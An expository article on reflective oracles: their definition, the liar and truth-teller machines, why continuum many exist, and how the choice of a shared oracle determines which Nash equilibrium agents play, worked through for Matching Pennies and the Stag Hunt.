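# Reflective Oracles: Why There Are Many, and How the Choice Among Them Selects an Equilibrium

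## What a reflective oracle is and the game theory it is used for

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the device itself. An oracle is something a program can query in a single step, and it may return answers that no ordinary program could compute. Ordinary oracles can't reliably predict programs that query them, because such a program can look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering questions about the probability of a program's output, and by answering at random when any definite answer would be wrong. Reflective oracles are used mainly in game theory, because agents that share one can predict each other without endlessly guessing at each other's guesses. Agents that use a shared oracle to maximise their expected utility play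 a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. More than one oracle satisfies the definition, and the equilibrium the agents play depends on which one they share.

The idea came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, in 2014 and 2015. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) set out a first version in the language of set theory. In a comment, Paul Christiano suggested a variant with coin-flipping programs. He and Jessica Taylor had worked out this variant after a MIRI workshop in 2013. Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015), shared a draft on it in February in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, and MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) presented the resulting paper in April.

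### Two programs that know each other's source code

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of Matching Pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails. Even wins a dollar if the choices match, and Odd wins it if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result, shows how to write two programs that each have access to the other's code, so this setup is not circular.

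Suppose each program could predict the other's move. Even is deterministic, so it plays either heads or tails. If it plays heads, Odd predicts this and plays tails. But Even predicts that too and plays tails, which is a contradiction. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so if both programs make definite moves, they cannot both predict correctly.

Even and Odd cannot predict each other by running each other's code, because Even would run Odd's code, which would run Even's code, and so on forever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe the same regress in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* for any group of players who all try to simulate one another. Each simulation would halt if the other players did not simulate back, but when all of them simulate, none reaches a decision.

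A halting oracle lets a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent who also has the oracle. It is a black box that reports whether any ordinary program ever stops, so a player who has it can avoid endless loops and determine what any ordinary program returns. But a player with the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, and *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that a halting oracle covers only machines that lack one. A stronger oracle could cover machines with halting oracles, but it would not cover players who had the stronger oracle. No oracle can give a definite, correct answer about every program, including those that use it, because a program could ask it "will I return 1?" and then return the opposite.

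Classical game theory solves this problem by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as "heads with probability 1/2". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Matching Pennies has exactly one, in which both players toss a fair coin. Against a fair coin, heads and tails win equally often, so neither player has a reason to switch. If one player's coin were biased, the opponent would have a single best reply, and the players would again keep switching in response to each other.

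Fallenstein and colleagues accept this solution but object to what it assumes. A problem in game theory must first list the players, as though they were a special kind of object, but in the physical world a player is no more special than a rock. They wanted programs that treat their opponents as part of the environment, and they wanted the randomness to come from the computation itself.

### The definition

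The programs in question are probabilistic oracle machines. Such a machine can do everything an ordinary program can, and it has two further instructions: it can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads, and it can call an oracle, O, which returns 0 or 1 and may itself behave randomly. A query is a pair (M, p). Here M is a probabilistic oracle machine that halts with probability 1 and returns either 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

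- if M, running with O, returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 with certainty;
- if M, running with O, returns 1 with probability less than p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

When the probability equals p exactly, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or randomize between them with any probability.

The definition is demanding because M, when running with O, may call O, even about M itself. Changing one of O's answers can change what many machines do, and therefore which answers are correct. So nobody can check the oracle one answer at a time.

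Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when they concern the same pair (M, p), so the probability of answering 1 to each query completely describes an oracle. Independence also protects players who rely on the oracle for their randomness. If the oracle chose a random answer to each query once and then always repeated it, Odd could make the same call as Even, learn Even's move and win every game. With independent answers, Odd can learn only the probabilities of Even's moves.

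A machine can estimate a probability to any desired precision using the oracle's yes-or-no answers about thresholds. It queries the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and halves the remaining interval each time. To keep the self-reference consistent, the oracle's answer is uninformative when the probability equals the threshold, so the machine cannot establish that a probability is exactly 1/2.

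Later work extends the definition to machines that may run for ever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a version in which each machine has a cut-off q. The oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it, and may randomise only at q itself. The cut-off must be at least the probability that the machine returns 1, and at most the probability that it does not return 0. For example, if a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, its q may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) instead lets the oracle randomise across the whole range between these bounds. For a machine that always halts with 0 or 1, the bounds are equal, and both versions reduce to the two conditions above.

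### The liar machine

The case that looks hardest for such an oracle is a program that contradicts it. Let M be the machine that returns 1 − O(M, 1/2). M queries O on whether M is more likely than not to return 1, then returns the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that O answers 1 to this query. M returns 1 exactly when O answers 0, so M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three possibilities.

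- If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is not greater than 1/2.
- If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is not less than 1/2.
- If 1 − x equals 1/2, the conditions permit any answer, and x = 1/2 fits.

So the oracle answers with a fair coin, and M returns 1 half the time. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query in the same way. The oracle still answers other queries about M deterministically, returning 1 for (M, 0.4) and 0 for (M, 0.6). By the same three steps, a liar machine built on the threshold 0.3 returns 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle needs biased coins as well as fair ones.

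Matching Pennies between programs now has a consistent solution. Let 1 stand for heads, let Even return O(Odd, 1/2), and let Odd return 1 − O(Even, 1/2). If Odd played heads with probability above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 about Odd, and Even would play heads for certain. The oracle would then answer 1 about Even, and Odd would play tails, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so Odd plays heads with probability exactly 1/2. Odd can be random only if the oracle's answer about Even is random, which requires Even to play heads with probability exactly 1/2 too. Both programs therefore play the equilibrium, using randomness that comes only from the oracle.

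### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle must answer infinitely many queries at once, and the answers can all depend on one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one such oracle exists. Mathematicians usually use theorems of this kind to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

The argument here adapts Fallenstein's 2014 version to machines. Suppose we run every machine with some oracle O, whether or not O's answers are correct, and record the probability that each machine returns 1. We can then define a corrected oracle whose answers match those records. When a recorded probability exactly equals the threshold, any odds count as correct, so O may have more than one correction. But the machines may behave differently when they run with the corrected oracle instead of O, which could make its answers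 wrong. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, meaning that it is one of its own corrections.

For the liar machine, one can plot the process on a square, with x, the probability that the current oracle answers 1, on the horizontal axis and the corrected value on the vertical axis. When x is below 1/2, the machine mostly returns 1, so the corrected value is 1; when x is above 1/2, the corrected value is 0. At x = 1/2 every value from 0 to 1 counts as correct, so a vertical segment joins the two halves of the graph. An unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must cross the diagonal, where the corrected value equals the current one, and this line crosses it at 1/2. If the oracle could not randomise, the vertical segment would be missing and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

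Kakutani's theorem extends this picture to many queries at once. Roughly, it guarantees a fixed point when three conditions hold: the space of candidates has no gaps or missing edges; every candidate has at least one correction, and any blend of two corrections is also a correction; and when a sequence of candidates and their corrections converges, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit of the candidates. Oracles meet these conditions. The 2015 proof tracks each machine's output probability alongside the oracle's answers, one step of computation at a time, so it also covers machines that never halt. It also gives a stronger result: for any oracle and any chosen set of queries, there is another oracle that is correct on that set and agrees with the original everywhere else.

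The theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, but not that it is unique. The liar machine's graph crosses the diagonal once, but other machines have graphs that cross it several times. The proof, which Leike and colleagues describe as non-constructive, does not single out a crossing. They also give an algorithm whose successive approximations converge on one particular reflective oracle, but there is no way to tell from the algorithm how close an approximation is. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. The machines' source code and the definition of a reflective oracle therefore do not determine which fixed point the machines get. This matters to the players in a game with several equilibria, because the choice of equilibrium, in Fallenstein's phrase, "gets outsourced to the oracle".

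### Equilibrium, efficiency and two rules of choice

Game theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes it, studies decisions in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Two small games show how much can hang on the choice of equilibrium, and where that choice runs out. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

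| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

And this is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always does better by defecting, earning 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has three. Hunting hare always pays 3, while hunting stag pays 4 if the other hunter also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so stag is the better choice when the other hunts stag with probability above 3/4. Both players hunt stag in one equilibrium and hare in another. In the third, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and earns 3 on average.

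An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not efficient, since mutual cooperation would give both players 3 instead of 1. When only one player defects, the outcome is efficient because every other outcome gives the defector less. An efficient outcome can therefore be unfair. In the Stag Hunt, the only efficient outcome is for both players to hunt stag. This is also an equilibrium, so players can reach an efficient outcome by playing the right equilibrium, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma has no efficient equilibrium.

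An agent's decision theory determines how it picks its action. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow this rule. In their toy example, a robot works out what would happen if the output signal of its decision-making component were replaced with a 0, and then with a 1. Action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, so the robot takes action 0.

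Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the action that would be the best news to learn one has performed. EDT also takes the $20. The two theories disagree in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. A CDT agent holds the copy's move fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 3q + 1, so the agent defects whatever q is. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. An EDT agent can also cooperate with an imperfect copy. If the other player's move matches the agent's own with probability m, whichever move the agent makes,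 cooperating earns 3m on average and defecting earns 4 − 3m, so the agent cooperates when m is above 2/3.

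## How many reflective oracles there are

Every reflective oracle must answer the liar machine with a fair coin flip. The oracle has more than one possible answer for a program that agrees with it instead of contradicting it. Let M be the machine that returns O(M, 1/2). M queries the oracle on whether M is more likely than not to return 1, then returns the answer. M is the program counterpart of the sentence "This sentence is true", which philosophers call the truth-teller.

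Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, 1/2). M returns 1 exactly when the oracle answers 1, so M also returns 1 with probability x.

- If x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. Then x = 1, M always returns 1, and the answer is correct.
- If x is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. Then x = 0, M never returns 1, and the answer is again correct.
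- If x equals 1/2, the conditions allow any answer, including the fair coin that makes x equal to 1/2.

So 0, 1/2 and 1 are the only consistent probabilities. If an oracle answered 1 with probability 0.7, M would return 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would then have to answer 1 every time. On the square used earlier for the liar machine, the truth-teller's graph runs along the bottom edge to 1/2, rises vertically to the top edge and continues along it. The graph meets the diagonal at two corners and in the centre.

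The liar and the truth-teller are both programs that call the oracle once, to check whether their own chance of returning 1 exceeds 1/2. Suppose such a program returns 1 with probability a after the answer 0 and with probability b after the answer 1, where neither a nor b is exactly 1/2. The answer 0 is consistent when a is below 1/2, and the answer 1 is consistent when b is above 1/2. A random answer is consistent only if it makes the program return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which requires a and b to be on opposite sides of 1/2. A program that tends to contradict the oracle, with a above 1/2 and b below, therefore has one consistent answer, while a program that tends to agree with it, with a below 1/2 and b above, has three. For example, a program that returns the oracle's answer 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise has three consistent answers, under which it returns 1 with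 probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

### The count

Each of the truth-teller's three possible answers belongs to a different reflective oracle, provided that the answer can be extended to a complete one. Theorem 2.1(ii), the stronger existence result of Fallenstein and colleagues, makes such an extension possible. It turns any oracle O into an oracle O′ that is correct on a chosen set R of queries and unchanged elsewhere. The theorem does not guarantee that the unchanged answers are correct. For example, if the oracle's answer to the liar machine were fixed at 0, that answer would still be wrong even if all the others adjusted to it.

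Fallenstein and colleagues do not count the reflective oracles, but the number follows from their theorem:

1. Write infinitely many copies of the truth-teller, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which differ only in some idle instructions. Each Mᵢ returns O(Mᵢ, 1/2).
2. Choose 0, 1/2 or 1 for each copy, in any pattern, and take any oracle O that answers the queries (Mᵢ, 1/2) according to the pattern.
3. Let R contain every other query, and apply the theorem. The new oracle O′ is correct on R and keeps the chosen answers for the copies.
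4. Check the frozen answers. Each copy makes only one call, whose answer is frozen, so it returns 1 with exactly the chosen probability. The three cases above show that this answer is correct, so O′ is reflective on all queries.

Different patterns give different oracles. There are as many infinite patterns of three symbols as there are real numbers, a quantity mathematicians call the continuum, so there are at least that many reflective oracles. There cannot be more, because a query consists of a finite program and a rational number, so we can number the queries 1, 2, 3 and so on. An oracle assigns each query a number from 0 to 1, and there are only continuum many ways to do that.

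An argument by Wyeth and colleagues also implies that there are uncountably many reflective oracles. They start with a closed set of programs, whose members query the oracle only about each other. Any correct set of answers about a closed set extends to a full reflective oracle. They use this to show that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. A single oracle gives each program one distribution, and there are only countably many programs, so countably many oracles could not cover the uncountably many distributions.

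Some reflective oracles solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. We get one by choosing the answer for Mᵢ to be 1 if the i-th ordinary program halts and 0 if it does not. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. The two results are compatible because the method here works only with an oracle that contains this pattern of answers.

Most reflective oracles also cannot be approximated by any program. A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses at each of its values that converges to the right one. Wyeth and colleagues note that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. In fact, almost none are, because there are only countably many programs and so only countably many limit-computable oracles. If someone chose the answers for M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on by rolling a die, the probability of getting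 a pattern that any program could approximate would be zero.

### Where the freedom comes from

Ties are the mildest source of freedom in choosing a reflective oracle. Let C be a program that flips a fair coin and returns the result, and consider the query (C, 1/2). Fallenstein and colleagues read the answer 1 as "the probability of returning 1 is at least p" and the answer 0 as "it is at most p", so both answers are true in a tie. C behaves the same way whichever answer the oracle gives, but other programs can depend on it. For example, a program that returns O(C, 1/2) can have any probability from 0 to 1 of returning 1, depending on how the oracle handles the tie. This tie alone therefore gives a continuum of reflective oracles.

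When a program is self-referential, the oracle's answer about it can affect the behaviour that the answer describes. C flips a fair coin under every oracle, but the truth-teller's behaviour depends entirely on the oracle's answer. It always returns 1 under some oracles, never does under others, and flips a fair coin under the rest. Several programs can also refer to one another in a circle. If A returns O(B, 1/2) and B returns O(A, 1/2), then both always return 1, both always return 0, or both flip fair coins. When the programs are players in a game, these alternatives are the game's different Nash equilibria.

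The remaining freedom concerns programs that may never halt. A program that runs forever returns neither 0 nor 1, but the oracle must still answer queries about it. Meulemans and colleagues describe the oracle as redistributing the probability of never halting between the two outputs. *Multibit reflective oracles*, a post about oracles that return whole strings of bits, applies the same idea to longer outputs. The oracle may "fill in" probability only where the machine stops producing output, and it must give each string at least the probability that the machine produces it.

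No oracle could reliably report that a program never halts, even with randomisation, although that answer would seem more accurate here. Suppose an oracle H reported whether a program's probability of halting is greater than 1/2, and could answer at random when it is exactly 1/2. Consider a program that repeatedly queries H about itself and halts the first time H answers no. If H has any fixed chance of answering no, the program halts with probability 1, so H should always answer yes. But if H always answers yes, the program never halts, so H should answer no.

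- If the program halts with probability above 1/2, H always answers yes, and the program never halts.
- If it halts with probability below 1/2, H answers no at once, and the program halts.
- If H has any chance of answering no, repeated queries will eventually produce a no, so the program halts with probability 1. If H has no such chance, the program halts with probability 0. So the probability is never exactly 1/2, and a tie cannot occur.

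A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it can assign the missing probability. Let T query the oracle on (T, 1/2) repeatedly and return 1 the first time the answer is 0. If the oracle had any chance of answering 0, T would return 1 with probability 1, which would require the oracle to answer 1 every time, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore always answer 1, so T runs forever. This is consistent because the oracle counts T's missing probability towards the output 1.

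Computability theorists study a similar freedom in the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named. The input is a program that returns true, returns false or never halts. A guesser must give the program's output if it halts, and may answer either way if it doesn't. Many different oracles can do this. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* gives a proof that no single program can solve the halting problem whichever of these oracles it is given. A commenter on the post adds that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines equipped with one is no harder than the halting problem for ordinary machines. So the continuum of reflective oracles includes some low ones, as well as the one above that encodes the whole halting problem.

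The definition determines how much freedom an oracle has when a program does not halt. Wyeth and colleagues call the stricter version, which has a single cut-off for each program, a step reflective oracle. The looser version of Leike and colleagues does not require answers at different thresholds to be consistent. In the earlier example, where the machine returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, a looser oracle could answer 0 at the threshold 0.35 and 1 at the threshold 0.45. These answers would mean that the probability is both at most 0.35 and at least 0.45.

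Step oracles and looser ones behave differently when a program estimates a probability by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose a looser oracle answers every query about some endless program with a fair coin. Each run of the search then ends at a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues handle such cases by using the average result, which here is 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues point out that with a step oracle, the search converges on the cut-off even if a query lands exactly on it and gets a random answer. The step version also extends more easily to programs with more than two possible outputs, where the oracle has to give the outputs probabilities that add up to 1.

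Every step oracle satisfies the looser definition, but the stricter definition rules out some oracles that the looser one allows. This does not reduce the number of oracles, because the truth-tellers always halt and both definitions treat them alike. The stricter definition also does not require the oracle to treat similar programs alike. Two programs that both run forever may have cut-offs of 0 and 1, although their output is indistinguishable.

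### What all reflective oracles agree on

If a program always halts with 0 or 1 and never consults the oracle, its probability of outputting 1 is the same under every reflective oracle. That probability fixes the oracle's answer at every threshold except the one equal to it, where reflective oracles can differ.

Wyeth and colleagues' Lemma 10 extends this agreement to distributions over whole sequences. They call a distribution estimable if an ordinary program can calculate its probabilities to any requested precision. For each estimable distribution, they construct one program that produces it under every reflective oracle. Without calling the oracle, the program estimates the probability of each possible next symbol given the symbols so far, then draws one at random with those odds. The calculation can fail only after a string that has probability zero, since it would involve dividing by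 zero. The program may then run forever, and different oracles may assign different probabilities to the next symbol, but this doesn't affect the distribution over whole sequences because the string has no chance of occurring.

Some programs that consult the oracle, such as the liar machine, also behave identically under all reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether there is a non-estimable distribution that programs can produce under every reflective oracle. Their question allows a different program for each oracle, which is a weaker condition than the one Lemma 10 establishes.

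Predictors that use different reflective oracles also agree on computable patterns. Kusum studies a predictor that does nearly as well as any program using the same oracle, and the theorems hold for any reflective oracle. Suppose every even bit in a stream repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The probability that the predictor gives to the correct even bit approaches 1, whichever oracle it uses. Solomonoff induction, the well-known version of this predictor for computable hypotheses, can fail to learn this rule unless one first rescales its probabilities to add up to 1.

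### Why reflective oracles do not blend or vary smoothly

Averaging reflective oracles does not, in general, avoid the need to choose between them, because the set of reflective oracles is not convex. A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. A weighted average of two oracles answers each query with the weighted average of their probabilities. If one oracle answers the truth-teller with 0 and another answers it with 1, an average that gives the second a weight of 0.7 answers 1 with probability 0.7, which is not one of the three consistent values. An equal average gives a consistent answer here, but it fails for a truth-teller built on the threshold 0.3, whose consistent values are 0, 0.3 and 1.

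The set of reflective oracles need not be convex, even though the existence proof uses convexity. The proof relies on the fact that a blend of two corrections of the same oracle is also a correction of that oracle. Each reflective oracle is a correction of itself, but a blend of two reflective oracles need not be a correction of itself. A later variant of the definition does give a convex set. It is based on drawing one whole oracle at random for everyone to share, rather than averaging the oracles' answers.

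The gaps between consistent answers also cause problems when programs change gradually. Let M be a program that returns the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2) with probability 1/3, and otherwise returns the result of a coin flip that gives 1 with probability t. M returns 1 with probability x/3 + 2t/3, where x is again the probability that the oracle answers 1.

| Coin's bias t | Consistent values of x | Probability that M returns 1 |
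|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 |

The answer 0 is consistent only when t is at most 3/4, and the answer 1 only when t is at least 1/4. When t is between 1/4 and 3/4, there is also a random answer, x = 3/2 − 2t, which falls from 1 to 0 as t rises.

Suppose someone picks a reflective oracle for each value of t. As t rises from 0 to 1, the answer must start at 0 and end at 1. The random answer cannot connect these smoothly, because it falls from 1 at t = 1/4 to 0 at t = 3/4. The chosen answer must therefore jump somewhere between these values of t, though one can choose where. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1/2, M's probability of returning 1 rises abruptly from 1/3 to 2/3, even though its code has hardly changed.

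It is hard to analyse what an agent gains by altering its own program, because even a tiny alteration may force a different oracle, which can change what every other program does. We also can't apply Kakutani's theorem a second time to find programs and oracles that suit each other, because the theorem requires the set of acceptable oracles for each program to be convex, which it may not be.

### What the limit-computable oracle selects

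Leike and colleagues' algorithm singles out one reflective oracle from the continuum. It lists all queries in a fixed order. At stage k, it gives each of the first k queries a provisional answer that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects the answers if they conflict with the results. For example, if a machine has returned 1 with total probability above p within those k steps, the answer at threshold p has to be 1.

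If the answers pass, the algorithm adds the next query and looks for answers to the longer list. It may adjust earlier answers, but by smaller amounts at each stage. If several continuations pass, it picks one, and if none does, it backtracks. Some path through the search never reaches a dead end, because rounding off the answers of any reflective oracle gives provisional answers that pass every test. Each stage offers only finitely many options, so the algorithm revisits each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge. Wyeth and colleagues adapt the search to step oracles by adding tests, such as requiring that the answers about a given machine never rise as the threshold rises.

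The selection happens at the instruction "pick one", and neither paper gives a reason to prefer one option over another. Suppose the truth-teller's query (M, 1/2) comes first in the list. If the search tries lower answers first, it settles on 0, because some reflective oracles give that answer and the search never has to abandon it. If it tries higher answers first, it settles on 1.

The order of the list matters too. Let N be a program that returns 1 − O(M, 1/2), the opposite of the truth-teller's output. Suppose the search tries lower answers first and gives priority to queries earlier in the list. If (M, 1/2) comes before (N, 1/2), M gets the answer 0, so M always returns 0 and N always returns 1. If (N, 1/2) comes first, N gets the answer 0, which is correct only if N returns 1 with probability at most 1/2. That rules out 0 for M, so M gets the next lowest consistent value, 1/2, and both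 programs return 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The order of the list depends on how someone chose to number programs and fractions. That order and the rule for trying answers determine which oracle the search selects, regardless of which outputs would be good for anyone. A designer can therefore steer the search by changing either one. For example, a designer who wanted the truth-teller to return 1 could list its query first and try high answers first, and the resulting oracle would still be limit-computable.

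## How the shared oracle determines which Nash equilibrium is played

Nothing else depends on whether a truth-teller returns 0 or 1. But when the programs are players in a game, the choice between consistent answers also determines the players' payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues show this with a program that uses the oracle to find its own best action.

### Building the best-responding agent

The construction starts with a world program, W, which simulates the agent's environment and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is uncertain about its environment, W first draws one of the agent's hypotheses at random, with the probability the agent assigns to it, then simulates it. W runs the agent's decision program, A, when the agent acts. Other parts of W may call the oracle too.

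To compare actions, the agent needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. A counterfactual world program, W(a), simulates the same environment with action a in place of A's output. When a is the action that A takes, W(a) and W must agree. A utility function gives each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. Rescaling payoffs to fit this range doesn't change which action is best.

Two agents that each estimated their actions' expected utilities by running W(0) and W(1) many times would simulate each other forever. An agent could instead use the oracle to estimate both values by repeatedly halving an interval around each one. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this method fails when the values are equal, because no level of precision can distinguish them and the agent never learns that it can stop. Such ties matter here because a player who randomises at equilibrium must be exactly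 indifferent between the actions.

Fallenstein and colleagues' agent therefore leaves the comparison itself to the oracle. Write u(1) and u(0) for the utilities that result from one run of W(1) and one run of W(0). The comparison machine, E, is

E = flip((u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2),

where flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving turns it into a probability. Averaged over everything random in the two simulations, E returns 1 with probability one half plus half the difference in expected utility. That is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 in a tie. The agent's whole program is then a single oracle call: A returns O(E, 1/2).

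In the toy example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Let their utilities be 1 and 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

By Theorem 3.1 of the 2015 paper, A takes a utility-maximising action if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). A maximiser must take action 1 when that action has the higher expected utility, and a reflective oracle must answer 1 when E returns 1 with probability above 1/2. The proof shows that these two requirements are the same, as are the two for 0. In a tie, a maximiser may take either action or randomise, and a reflective oracle may give either answer or randomise. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

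### From one agent to an equilibrium

The same construction works for several players. The world program runs the decision programs A₁ to Aₙ and computes the outcome from their actions. Player i's counterfactual program replaces only player i's action and runs the other players' programs unchanged. Player i builds a comparison machine Eᵢ from its own counterfactual program and utility function, and returns O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

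The definitions are circular, since E₁ runs A₂, whose code refers to E₂, which runs A₁, whose code refers back to E₁. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The programs also finish quickly, because A₂ only queries the oracle about E₂ and never runs it. Within E₁, A₂ is an ordinary subroutine of the environment, just as a weather simulation would be, and nothing marks it as a player.

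Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1. By Theorem 4.1, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (E₁, 1/2) to (Eₙ, 1/2). When Eᵢ runs the other players' programs, they make fresh oracle calls, which are independent of one another and of the calls in the real game. The simulated opponents therefore choose actions with the same probabilities as the real ones, so Eᵢ compares player i's actions against the strategies the others actually use. By Theorem 3.1, player i best-responds to those strategies exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2). A reflective oracle meets this condition for every player, so agents of this kind that share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium.

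Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Take the equilibrium probabilities s₁ to sₙ and fix the oracle's answers to the players' queries at those values. By Theorem 2.1(ii), the extension theorem used earlier to count the oracles, all the other answers can be made correct without changing these. The players make no other oracle calls, so they play the equilibrium strategies, and by Theorem 4.1 the fixed answers are then correct too. The argument also covers equilibria with irrational probabilities, which some games with three or more players have, because an oracle may answer 1 with any real probability.

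Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn oracles into games (Theorem 5.1). They start with a finite set of queries about machines that call the oracle only on queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. They then build a game whose equilibria all give correct answers for the set. Each query (M, p) has a main player, whose chance of playing 1 represents the oracle's chance of answering 1. The payoff for playing 0 is p, and the average payoff for playing 1 is the probability that M returns 1. Additional players represent repeated oracle calls, and a variant of Matching Pennies forces them to randomise as the main players do.

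For the truth-teller, the game has three players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0 and x for playing 1, where x is the main player's chance of playing 1, which the second player copies. The equilibria are at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which are the truth-teller's three consistent answers. For query sets of this kind, any method that finds an equilibrium of the larger game therefore also finds a reflective oracle.

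### The Stag Hunt worked through

Dividing the Stag Hunt's payoffs by 4 gives a utility of 1 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3/4 for hunting hare. Let action 1 be hunting stag, and let q be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag. Then hunting stag has expected utility q and hunting hare has 3/4, so E returns 1 with probability (q − 3/4 + 1)/2, which is (q + 1/4)/2. This is above 1/2 when q is above 3/4.

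Suppose that the second hunter goes for stag with probability above 3/4. The oracle must then answer 1 about the first hunter's machine, so the first hunter always hunts stag. That in turn requires the answer 1 about the second hunter's machine. If the second hunter's probability is below 3/4, the same steps end with both hunting hare. If it is exactly 3/4, the oracle may give any answer about the first hunter. But an answer other than 3/4 would force the second hunter to 0 or 1, so the first hunter's probability must be 3/4 too. Three possibilities remain:

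| Probability that each hunts stag | Probability that E returns 1 | Answers the oracle may give | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | only 0 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | any | 3 |
| 1 | 0.625 | only 1 | 4 |

Each hunter's program is like the truth-teller, except that it refers to itself indirectly, through the other hunter's program, and its threshold is 3/4 instead of 1/2. In the middle row, the hunters catch a stag together nine times in sixteen, and one of them goes for stag alone six times in sixteen. Each hunter's average payoff is still only what hunting hare would guarantee.

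With an oracle that gives the answers in the first row, both hunters hunt hare. This is each hunter's best response, because the other never hunts stag and hunting stag alone has a payoff of 0. The payoff table that E uses includes the 4 that each would get if both hunted stag, but E reaches that entry with probability 0. The program takes the other player's behaviour as given and compares two actions, so it never compares one equilibrium with another. A hunter could use the oracle to work out that hunting stag together has a payoff of 4, but the program has no step that would use this fact to change its action.

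Fallenstein and colleagues relate their agents to self-ratification, a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard proposed for causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best causal consequences once the agent considers what choosing it reveals. In Matching Pennies against a good predictor, heads fails this test for Odd, because choosing heads suggests that Even predicted it and will match. In the Stag Hunt, both actions pass. A hunter who chooses stag can infer that its partner predicted this and will choose stag too, and the same reasoning supports hare.

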